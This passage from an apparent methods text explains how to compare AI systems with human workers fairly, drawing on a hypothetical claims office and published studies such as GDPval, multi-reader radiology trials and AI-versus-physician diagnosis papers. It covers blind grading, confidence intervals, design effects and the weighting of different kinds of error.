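Jackson and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the disagreement might be genuine. They borrowed a figure from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates do several exercises, and where 34% to 38% of the variation in scores came from candidates doing better in some exercises than in others. If about a third of the variation between supervisors likewise reflects real differences in performance, the reliability of overall scores in one of the two British samples rises from about 0.50 to about 0.66. That share is a guess, because nobody has measured it for ordinary supervisors. But Jackson and colleagues also cite research by Burke and others, who found reliabilities of around 0.80 when two raters watched the same person at the same time. This suggests that supervisors disagree partly because they have seen different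 work.

For the claims office, this would reduce the AI's corrected score. If a third of the disagreement behind the 0.52 were genuine, the reliability would be 0.68, and the AI's 0.40 would become 0.49 instead of 0.55. The managers can avoid much of the dispute by having both supervisors judge the same work. Any remaining disagreement can't then come from the supervisors having seen different work, though they may still value different qualities in the same file.

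### Grading the work instead of the worker

If supervisors are going to judge the same work, they may as well judge it alongside the AI's, without knowing who did which. This removes most of the problems with appraisals. A grader who doesn't know whose work it is can't raise a score to reward loyalty or avoid a quarrel, and a strict grader will be equally strict with the people and the AI.

*GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), used this method to compare AI models with professionals. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a spreadsheet, a report or a set of slides. Each task took them about seven hours on average.

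For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation received the original request and background files and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison took over an hour. Each AI model tried every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. Graders judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

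Patwardhan and colleagues scored each grader's verdict 1 for the AI, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 70.8%, compared with the 50% that two people would reach by tossing coins. Even experienced professionals who spend an hour or more judging the same work therefore differ a good deal about which piece is better. Using three graders for each attempt makes the average verdict steadier.

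The researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time, which they describe as within five percentage points of the rate at which humans agreed with each other. However, its margin over the 50% expected by chance is about three quarters of a second human grader's. The automated grader was also less reliable on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier findings that models tend to favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human graders for this reason.

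The writing sometimes revealed its author even when the name was hidden. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Graders who recognised an AI might have scored it lower out of dislike or higher out of admiration, and the researchers could not tell how often either happened.

### What a win rate leaves out

Like a rating, a win rate places the AI above or below a person without showing how often either is wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In about 29% of verdicts, the expert judged the AI's work unfit for use, including 3% in which the expert called it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. In 23% of verdicts, the expert thought the AI's work was better than the human's. In most of the rest, the expert found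 the AI's work usable but weaker.

GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons. Even if it lost all the others, at most about 18% of its work was unfit for use. Nobody reviewed the professionals' work in the same way, so a company choosing between GPT-5 and its staff lacks the human figure it would need for comparison.

The test also makes the AI look better by counting ties in its favor. If two equally good workers tie on 20% of tasks, each wins 40% and "wins or ties" on 60%. Parity is therefore 50% plus half the share of ties, so the 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 was somewhat further from parity than it looks.

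The human baseline was strong in some ways. The researchers accepted fewer than a tenth of applicants, and each human answer came from the person who had written the task. But the tasks were unusually easy to delegate. The request contained everything the AI needed, and the AI never had to call a customer or use a company's own software. When the researchers shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

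### Later results and critics

Scores have risen quickly. Arora's 2025 review, also called *GDPVAL*, discusses the 70.9% that GPT-5.2 achieved against professionals, and the original researchers' *GDPval* poster for a 2026 conference gives about 74% for the best model. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ties can't explain a score of 84.9%, because two equal workers would have to tie on 70% of tasks to reach it. On self-contained office tasks, the best models now usually match or beat experienced professionals.

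OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). Newer models appear in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which gives Elo scores, a rating used in chess that is based on players' results against one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1,830. By the usual Elo formula, Opus would win about 55% of contests between them, and the margins of error overlap. These scores can help a buyer choose between models, but they don't show whether a model performs better than the buyer's staff.

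Many evaluators now use an AI as the judge. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare masked pieces of work from GDPval. The researchers checked this judge against two other AI judges, and each pair gave exactly the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the 70.8% for people, because the original formula gives half a point when one grader sees a tie and the other a winner. AI judges may also agree because they share the same tastes. An organisation that wants to use one should first have people grade a sample of the same work.

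Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to build a general test from shares of GDP or lists of occupations, because they expect AI's early revenue to come from a few fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. Their own test, on which the best model scores 12%, covers those fields and deliberately leaves out insurance. Their criticism makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it matters little to the claims office, because neither their test nor GDPval measures how well an AI handles claims. GDPval's finance occupations include customer service staff and financial analysts but not claims handlers.

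### A blind comparison in the claims office

The office can apply the method to its own work. It already has error rates for decisions to pay or refuse, and a way to check valuations. The letters explaining those decisions have no single right answer, so it has relied on appraisals to judge them.

Suppose the managers take 200 recent files and have the AI write a letter for each. A clerk removes the names, puts the AI's letter and the handler's into the same template and shuffles them. Two reviewers from another insurer read each pair independently. They choose the better letter or call a tie, then say whether each letter is fit to send. Where they disagree, a third reviewer decides. The managers also include some pairs in which handlers wrote both letters, to see how often reviewers call a tie between two human-written letters.

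The reviewers prefer the AI's letter in 90 files and the handler's in 70, and rate the other 40 as ties. The seller could truthfully advertise that the AI "wins or ties 65% of the time". Counting each tie as half a win gives 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 61%, so the AI may be no better than the handlers.

The reviewers also find 12 of the handlers' 200 letters unfit to send, and 10 of the AI's 200. The office could not have calculated these error rates, 6% and 5%, from years of appraisal forms. The two-letter gap could easily be chance, and the office would need to compare several thousand letters to be confident of a real difference that small. It may find the unfit letters themselves more useful than the rates. If the handlers' 12 are mostly curt and the AI's 10 mostly promise money the policy doesn't cover, the managers will care more about that than about the percentages.

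## Comparing the AI with the spread of human performance

Senior staff marked the claims office's decisions and found that the handlers got 8% wrong and the AI got 7% wrong. But the 8% is an average across careful and careless handlers, and each customer's claim goes to just one of them. The managers need to know where the AI ranks among their staff and how certain that ranking is.

### The AI's place among twenty handlers

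Suppose the 1,000 re-checked claims came from twenty handlers, with fifty claims each.

| Mistakes in fifty claims | Error rate | Number of handlers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0% to 2% | 4 |
| 2 or 3 | 4% to 6% | 6 |
| 4 or 5 | 8% to 10% | 5 |
| 6 or 7 | 12% to 14% | 2 |
| 8 to 10 | 16% to 20% | 3 |

The AI has a lower error rate than the staff average, but it beats only ten of the twenty handlers. The average is high because five people made half of the 80 mistakes.

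Some of this spread is luck. If all twenty handlers were equally good, with a true error rate of 8%, the best of them would still typically make one mistake or none in fifty claims, and the worst would make seven or eight. A handler who made four mistakes could have a true error rate from 3% to 19%. To measure one person's rate to within two percentage points, the office would have to re-check about 700 of her claims.

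The office can estimate how much of the spread comes from real differences between handlers. Their error rates have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, and luck alone would produce about 3.8. Variances add, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about √(5.6² − 3.8²), or 4 points. Real differences account for slightly more than half of the variance, so the best estimate of each handler's true error rate is a little over halfway from the average to her own score. That estimate is about 14% for the handler who got 20% wrong and about 4% for the one who made no mistakes.

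The AI's rank is also uncertain. Its true error rate could be from about 5.5% to 8.7%, so it might beat as few as seven handlers or as many as thirteen. Anyone who reports that "the AI outperformed 50% of staff" should give that range, the number of people and the number of claims each person decided.

Estimates of an AI's percentile among humans can be very uncertain when few people take the test. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test with 37 questions, compared AI models with five people. The best estimate put OpenAI's GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the researchers could be 95% confident only that it was at the 86th or higher. The best estimate for GPT-4.1 was the 53rd percentile, but they could be confident only that it was at the 91st or lower, which excludes just the top 9% of human performance. The small number of people contributed about as much uncertainty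 as the small number of questions, and variation between the models' runs contributed less.

A single weak reader can also pull down an average. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists and an AI looked for a bowel blockage in children's X-rays. The AI correctly cleared 81.7% of the children who did not have it, and the radiologists together cleared significantly fewer, 77.1%. But two of the radiologists cleared 87.2% and 89%, while the third cleared 55%. A hospital that employed either of the first two would have had no reason to prefer the AI for avoiding false alarms, though it would have had reason to prefer it for finding blockages, because the AI found 81.7% of them and the radiologists found about half.

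A study with many readers still hides the spread in their performance if its analysis reduces them to one average reader. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI with 1,258 British mammogram readers on test sets full of difficult cases. Its "modelled" average reader found cancer in 278 of the 318 breasts that had it and correctly cleared 79.2% of the others. The AI found 282 and correctly cleared 87.4%. Lunit, which makes the AI, paid for the research but had no part in producing it.

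Taib and colleagues also plotted how often each reader found cancers and cleared healthy breasts, which is the right plot for a screening unit, but their main statistical tests use only the averages. Their result also depends on the score at which the AI calls a woman back. When they lowered that score until the AI raised as many false alarms as the average reader, it found 293 cancers. A unit would have to set that score before it could work out how many of its readers the AI would beat.

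### Marking both on the same claims

The senior staff marked the handlers and the AI on the same 1,000 claims, so the office can compare the two results on each claim, which is called a paired comparison.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff right** | 880 | 40 |
| **Staff wrong** | 50 | 30 |

The 880 claims that both got right and the 30 that both got wrong do not favour either side. The comparison rests on the other 90. If only the staff were wrong on *b* claims and only the AI on *c*, out of *n*, then

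AI's advantage = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

The advantage is 10 / 1,000, or 1.0 percentage point. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in that figure, is √89.9 / 1,000, or 0.95 points. The 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the advantage, from about −0.9 to +2.9 points.

Showing superiority, meaning that the AI is better than the staff, requires the whole interval to lie above zero. The lower end is −0.9, so the AI may be slightly worse. Showing non-inferiority only requires the interval to lie above minus the non-inferiority margin. If the managers agreed beforehand to accept a shortfall of up to 1 point, the AI passes, because −0.9 is above −1.0.

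The AI only just passes. If it had made errors on two more claims that the staff got right, the lower end of the interval would have fallen to −1.1. The result also depends on testing the staff and the AI on the same claims. If the office had given each a separate set of 1,000 claims, the interval would have run from −1.3 to +3.3 and the AI would have failed. Pairing the results this way narrows the interval because some claims are hard for everyone, and these count against both the staff and the AI.

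The calculation assumes the senior staff's marks are correct. Correcting for their mistakes leaves the gap at about one point, provided those mistakes are independent of the ones the handlers and the AI make.

### Allowing for differences between handlers

The standard error above is calculated as if the 1,000 claims were independent. But each handler decided fifty claims, and a careless handler is careless on many of them. If the office had happened to draw a few more careless handlers, the AI's advantage would have been larger.

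The intraclass correlation measures this effect. Each claim scores +1 if only the handler was wrong, −1 if only the AI was, and 0 otherwise. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in these scores that comes from lasting differences between handlers. Even a value as small as 0.02 would correspond to the 4-point spread in true error rates estimated above.

The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of the result. With *m* claims per handler, it is

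design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × intraclass correlation

which here is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The 1,000 claims are worth only about 505 independent ones. The standard error grows by √1.98 to 1.33 points, and the interval widens to about −1.6 to +3.6. The AI now fails the 1-point margin. With only twenty handlers, statisticians would multiply the standard error by 2.09 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval slightly further, to −1.8 to +3.8.

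Which interval is right depends on which handlers the AI is compared with. If the twenty handlers are the office's entire staff, and the managers want to know only whether the AI would do better than those twenty, the narrower interval applies. If the insurer has hundreds of handlers in other branches and tested twenty of them, the wider interval applies. If the office employs thirty and tested twenty, the interval runs from about −1.1 to +3.1, which just misses the margin.

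Staff also leave. If an office tests all twenty of its handlers this spring and replaces a third of them by next spring, it has in effect tested a sample of the people who do the job over that year.

### Many readers and many cases

Radiologists have worked on this problem for decades, because they often compare two kinds of scan by asking several doctors to read the same patients' images, a design called a multi-reader multi-case study. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has four to ten readers, and one of the two common ways to analyse it is a method that Obuchowski and Rockette proposed and Hillis later modified.

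Their model breaks down the score that a reader achieves with one kind of scan:

score = overall average + effect of the scan + reader's general skill + reader's particular skill with that scan + error

The errors are correlated because the readers saw the same patients, and an unusually hard set of patients lowers everyone's score. The statistical model estimates these correlations instead of treating each score as separate evidence. When people are compared with an AI working alone, only the human side has readers, but another set of people would still have had a different average.

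Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show how much depends on what counts as a sample. Using a study in which five radiologists looked for aortic tears on two kinds of MRI scan, they calculated how many patients a new five-reader study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference between the scans.

| What the researchers treat as a sample | Patients needed | Whom the result covers |
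|---|---|---|
| Readers and patients | 213 | Similar readers, similar patients |
| Patients only | 126 | These five readers, similar patients |
| Readers only | 166 | Similar readers, these patients |

A study needs fewer readers if its conclusions apply only to those readers. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any conclusion about readers who did not take part. They add that researchers too often don't state which population their results cover.

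Recent AI studies differ in whether their confidence intervals account for variation among the clinicians tested. In *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), three doctors who were not radiologists looked for fractures in 116 examinations with and without an AI's help. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling their data thousands of times to see how much the result changes. They resampled the examinations but not the doctors, and said that their conclusions hold only for those three. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) had 32 readers, so its researchers could resample both readers and patients. A hospital whose doctors took part in neither study should give more weight to intervals that account for both.

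Statistics cannot extend a result to people unlike those tested. Twenty handlers drawn from one branch can represent that branch, but not one that trains its staff differently or handles mostly farm insurance, however wide the interval.

### How large a study has to be

The office's re-check was too small to answer the question. If the AI is truly 1 point better than the staff, a re-check of 1,000 claims has only 56% power, meaning a 56% chance of showing that the AI meets the 1-point margin, even if every handler is equally good. The differences between handlers reduce that chance to about 32%.

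For 80% power, ignoring differences between handlers, the number of claims needed is

*n* = *v* × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (advantage + margin)²

where *v* is the variance of the claim scores, 0.09 here, and 0.84 is the figure that corresponds to 80% power. With an advantage and a margin of 0.01 each, the answer is about 1,760 claims. Only the sum of the two matters, as Hillis and Schartz also found: a study that expects an advantage of 0.02 and allows a margin of 0.03 needs the same size as one looking for a difference of 0.05. If the AI is no better than the staff, the sum halves and the office needs four times as many claims.

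Differences between handlers change the answer much more.

| Handlers tested | Claims needed from each | Total claims |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No number is enough | |
| 40 | 367 | 14,680 |
| 70 | 50 | 3,500 |
| 100 | 27 | 2,700 |

With twenty handlers, testing each on more claims measures those twenty more precisely but adds no information about handlers who were not sampled. Hillis and Schartz found the same limit in their example, where three readers could not reach 80% power even with 2,000 patients. An insurer with many branches should therefore test more people on fewer claims each. A single office that cannot find seventy handlers should test everyone it has and limit its conclusion to them.

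The intraclass correlation is the hardest input to know in advance. The office can estimate it from the first re-check, but an estimate from twenty handlers is rough, so the office should also calculate the sample size for a correlation of 0.04. At that value, 70 handlers would be too few no matter how many claims the office re-checked, and 100 handlers would need about 58 claims each.

### The 204 radiologists

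*An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* (Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues, 2023) was an early and unusually large attempt to set a human baseline for medical AI, and it shows what happens when researchers claim non-inferiority without these steps. In late 2020, 204 radiologists from 11 countries read chest X-rays, chest fluorography (a kind of X-ray that some countries use for screening) and mammograms on a website. Eight commercial AI models, in versions from the end of 2021, read the same images. Readers can learn little about current systems from the results, but the method is still instructive.

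The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image would get a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Images | Radiologists | AI | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.104 |
| Chest fluorography | 0.98 | 0.83 | below 0.01 |
| Mammography (general radiologists) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

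The study concluded that the AI was non-inferior to all radiologists on chest X-rays, and to the least experienced radiologists on the other two types of imaging. But it gave no non-inferiority margin and relied on the absence of a significant difference, and a small study will often miss a large difference in performance. On fluorography, first-year radiologists scored 0.96 and the AI 0.83. Because the comparison covered only 14 cases, that gap was not statistically significant and so counted as non-inferiority.

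On chest X-rays, the AI trailed by 0.05 with a p-value of 0.104, which implies that it could have been anywhere from about 0.11 behind to 0.01 ahead. It would have failed a non-inferiority test with any margin smaller than about 0.11.

The human baseline was also too strong in one respect. Arzamasov and colleagues took the median score of all the radiologists who read an image, generally five or more, and a group's median is usually more accurate than one person's judgment. A hospital where one radiologist reads each X-ray would have found the AI closer to its own staff. The AI score for chest X-rays was also an average, taken over four models that few hospitals would buy together. And because the analysis ignored differences between individual radiologists, it does not show how many of the 204 readers the AI beat.

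The breakdown by experience is more useful. Across all the images, the radiologists' scores rose from 0.93 in their first year to 0.97 after ten years, while the AI scored 0.87. The paper's discussion nevertheless says that AI outperformed novices. The AI did score higher than novices on chest X-rays, 0.92 to 0.87, but not overall.

### Whether an AI could replace one member of a panel

Some tasks, such as judging whether a letter to a customer is clear, have no reference standard. An organisation can then ask whether the AI agrees with a group of people as closely as a member of the group agrees with the others. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a statistical procedure for answering this question for annotators, the people who label data for researchers.

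At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The tester leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether that person or the AI agrees better with the others. Suppose three reviewers grade 100 letters. When the tester leaves out Reviewer A, the AI agrees better with the other two on 12 letters, A agrees better on 15, and they tie on 73. A is ahead by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.

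The test allows the AI to fall short by a margin, ε, because the AI costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for workers recruited online. At 0.2, the AI passes against reviewer A. At 0.1, it fails, because the data are compatible with a gap of almost 12 points. The tester repeats this for every reviewer, adjusts for having run several tests, and accepts the AI if it passes against at least half of them.

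So ε is a non-inferiority margin, and the verdict depends heavily on it. In the paper's trials on ten datasets, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The paper's rule of thumb also allows the AI the largest shortfall when it is compared with the best people. That makes sense to a researcher who pays experts by the hour, but a customer who would otherwise have had an expert might disagree.

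The procedure assumes that the group's shared opinion is a good substitute for the truth. An AI that always gave the majority's answer would get a perfect score, even if the majority was sometimes wrong. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose weak annotators, and ask researchers to report how well their annotators agree. Lopsided labels can also make an AI look better than it is. In one dataset, people gave 89% of summaries the top mark for consistency. A small Mistral model passed easily because it also gave mostly top marks, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's.

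*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. Its version repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. The AI passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 when each model used its best prompting method.

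Omar and colleagues' best evidence that their test is meaningful comes from photographs with known answers, on which people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine AI set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is unreliable when people barely agree with one another. In simulations, an AI that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. They also found that an AI that shares the majority's outlook will pass even if it ignores a minority's, and suggest testing each group separately where that matters.

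The claims office could use such a test to judge the tone of its letters. For decisions to pay or refuse, it has a reference standard and should use that, because scoring the AI on agreement with the handlers would reward it for copying their mistakes.

### Fewer errors but more harm

All of these comparisons count every mistake equally. Suppose the office separates the two kinds of error on its 1,000 claims, and the managers judge that refusing a valid claim does three times as much harm as paying an invalid one.

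| | Staff | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 20 | 35 |
| Invalid claims paid | 60 | 35 |
| All errors | 80 | 70 |
| Harm (refusals × 3 + payments × 1) | 120 | 140 |

The AI makes an eighth fewer errors than the staff but does a sixth more harm if a wrongful refusal counts as three times as bad as a wrongful payment. That weight is a judgment, and the AI does less harm than the staff only if it is set below 1.67. An insurer that counted only its own money would choose the AI, because wrongful refusals save it money, so the managers should agree on the weights before they see the results.

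Weighting also makes the comparison less certain, because the result depends heavily on a few serious errors. Suppose that, of the 30 claims both got wrong, 10 were refusals and 20 were payments. Applying the paired method to the harm scores gives an estimate that the AI does 20 more units of harm per 1,000 claims, with a 95% interval from 58 more to 18 fewer. The office would need several thousand claims to know which does more harm.

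In medicine, too, an AI and human experts can have similar overall accuracy but make different errors. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 screenings. Their overall accuracy was similar, but the AI found fewer of the cancers detected at screening and more of those that appeared between screening rounds. The comparison on the first group favours the radiologists because that group includes only cancers that radiologists found. A screening programme would still have to decide how much each kind of missed cancer matters before calling the two equal.

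In the claims office, the AI alone refused 25 valid claims. The managers should read all 25 files. If most come from customers who write poor English, the harm falls on a group that is unlikely to appeal, and no weight in the table accounts for that.

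## Checking published claims that AI matches or beats people

The claims office will also have to judge tests that other people ran. The seller may send a study in which an AI beat experienced professionals, and the staff union may reply with one in which an AI did badly. Neither study would have tested the office's handlers on the office's claims. The office can ask six questions to judge how much of a published result applies to its own workplace.

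1. Who were the people? They should do the job the AI would take over, at the level of the staff who do it now.
2. How many were there? Two people can't stand in for a profession, however many cases they judge.
3. What did they have to work with? This covers tools, colleagues, time and a reason to try. People can do worse in a test than at work, as Gur's radiologists did.
4. Which cases did they get? The AI should get the same ones, in roughly the mix that turns up at work.
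5. Who marked the answers, and did the markers know which were the AI's?
6. How uncertain is the result, and does the margin allow for other people as well as other cases?

The order matters because good answers to the later questions can't make up for bad answers to the earlier ones. A narrow confidence interval is little use if the people tested do a different job.

### Microsoft's diagnosis system

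In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its system MAI-DxO had solved up to 85% of a set of difficult medical cases, over four times the rate of experienced physicians. The announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), is based on the paper *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025).

Their test, SDBench, turns 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name the disease. A language model with the full case file reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for, and makes up plausible results for tests the journal never mentioned. Another model grades the diagnosis, and the researchers add up what the visits and tests would have cost. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel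 of five doctors, including one who argues against the favoured diagnosis and another who vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.

| | Correct | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 | about $14,900 |
| OpenAI's o3 model, used alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | about $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, a cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 | about $3,000 |
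| MAI-DxO with o3, the most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 | about $8,400 |

The system's highest accuracy and lowest cost come from different settings. At the setting that reaches 85.5% accuracy, it costs 2.4 times as much per case as the physicians. It still costs less per correct diagnosis, but that calculation ignores the cost of treating people for the wrong disease.

The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the cases range across all of medicine, but they acknowledge that generalists might refer these patients to specialists. They also ask whether an AI this broad should be compared with one physician or a hospital team, but they did not test a team. MAI-DxO itself imitates a panel of physicians,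 and its most accurate setting combines the work of several panels.

The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online source. Nori and colleagues explain that the original cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and that some search engines now add AI summaries. King and Nori say the physicians also worked without colleagues or textbooks, to allow "a fair comparison to raw human performance". Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy reply in *AI vs doctors* that these resources define modern medical practice. They also consider 21 generalists too few, and the cases too unusual, to support broad conclusions about doctors.

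The critics are right about the tools. Blocking the internet made sense because the physicians might have found the answers online, but a printed textbook or a colleague who had not read the case would have posed little risk. The researchers also asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent only 11.8 minutes on each. Nobody knows how much better they would have done with their usual resources and more time, but they would have needed to solve four times as many cases to match the AI.

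The other answers are more reassuring. The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases and the AI attempted all 304, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the mismatch did not help the AI. The marking model was built on o3, like MAI-DxO itself, and might have favoured answers like its own. But when Microsoft's physicians marked 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the model on five, and thought it too strict on four of those. The 21 physicians gave 764 diagnoses. Even if we count these as only 56 independent results, one per case, the physicians' true success rate on such cases would be between about 10% and 30%. The best physician solved 41%, less than the 49.3% solved by the older GPT-4o model.

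So the result is good evidence that AI beats unaided generalists on rare and puzzling cases, but it provides little evidence about ordinary patients. None of the patients in SDBench was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) adds that doctors write up such cases after they know the diagnosis, and that SDBench does not report missed time-critical diagnoses separately. The paper's own test uses 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain, counts those misses and includes a physician baseline.

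### Seventy-six emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. In one, the AI and the physicians assessed the same real patients at a Boston hospital.

The researchers randomly selected patients who had come to the emergency room and then been admitted to a medical ward or intensive care. For each patient, the AI and two senior internal medicine physicians listed up to five possible diagnoses at each of three moments, using the written record as it stood then. Two other physicians, both co-authors, determined the true diagnoses from the complete records and graded the lists without knowing who had written them. Software had put every list into the same format, and when the graders tried to guess the author, they answered "can't tell" 84% and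 94% of the time.

| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | AI | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to the ward | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is a careful comparison, but its main weakness is the small number of patients and physicians. At triage, the AI was right on nine more of the 76 patients than the better physician was. The researchers report significant differences at the first two stages. By the claims office's paired method, a lead of nine would be significant only if there were 21 or fewer patients on whom exactly one of the two was right. Any such test also applies only to these two physicians, who differed from each other by up to nine points. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for conclusions about anyone beyond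 those tested.

Neither physician compared with the AI in the Harvard study worked in emergency medicine. Yet the *Fortune* headline for Angelo (2026), *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, continued "in the ER". In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, published in You Can Know Things, Kristen Panthagani, who is training as an emergency physician, objected that nobody had tested emergency doctors. She added that emergency doctors first look for whatever could kill the patient, so a good one may fill a list of five diagnoses with unlikely but deadly conditions and score badly. NPR and TechCrunch changed their headlines about the study.

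Panthagani also points out that the AI's lead faded at admission, the stage at which internists usually take over. This may be because the internists were then doing their normal job, or because the fuller record left less room for one reader to beat another. The study cannot separate these explanations, but a repeat with emergency doctors could. The repeat should also count missed deadly conditions, which Brodeur and colleagues counted only in a set of teaching cases, where an earlier o1 model did not do significantly better than physicians.

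The researchers are more cautious than the headlines. They describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept because emergency decisions usually concern urgency and immediate treatment. They also note that the AI and the doctors saw only text. Arjun Manrai, a senior author, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the results do not support replacing doctors, "despite what some companies are likely to say". Adam Rodman, another senior author, told Narang (*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*) that the study validates the models' diagnostic performance but does not show that deploying them improves care. The researchers posted an earlier version as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). Its emergency results were within three points of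 the final ones, but the published title dropped "superhuman".

Outside experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* mostly praised the method. But Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the researchers did not analyse which patients the AI got wrong, so its errors might be concentrated among older people or those who speak little English.

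The AI was also outdated by the time the paper appeared. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and according to the paper, newer models had since replaced it. Current models would probably score higher, but the human baseline still comes from two internists.

### The 89% and the 34%

Another experiment in the same paper produced a much larger gap, and readers should not confuse the two. On five written cases about managing a patient, the median score was 89% for o1-preview and 34% for physicians using conventional resources.

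The physicians' scores came from an earlier trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, in which 92 physicians worked on the cases between November 2023 and April 2024. Brodeur and colleagues gave the same cases to the newer model and had two physicians grade its answers with the trial's scoring guide, so the physicians' and the model's answers were graded in separate studies.

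In a letter to *Science*, reproduced by allenlimd in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a reader of the paper argues that the scoring guide rewards long lists. One question, about unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts none for unnecessary tests. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food. An AI that lists everything will therefore beat a doctor who orders only the three tests that matter. The reader adds that the AI's lead was small or absent where the scoring rewarded focus.

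The objection is reasonable because unnecessary tests cost money and can harm patients, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 also tends to write at length, and it scored only 42% on the same cases. A study could check this by limiting both sides to the same number of suggestions, as the emergency experiment did with five diagnoses, or by deducting points for needless tests.

### Images, speech and translation

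Older claims of human parity show what can happen when researchers measure the people again.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a 4.94% error rate on ImageNet, against 5.1% for people, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses. The human figure came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, labelling 1,500 images, so sampling error alone was about 1.1 points either way, seven times the machine's lead. A second annotator, who had practised less, got about 12% wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which reported the human test, predicted that experts in the finer categories would make far fewer errors. The 2015 paper warned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

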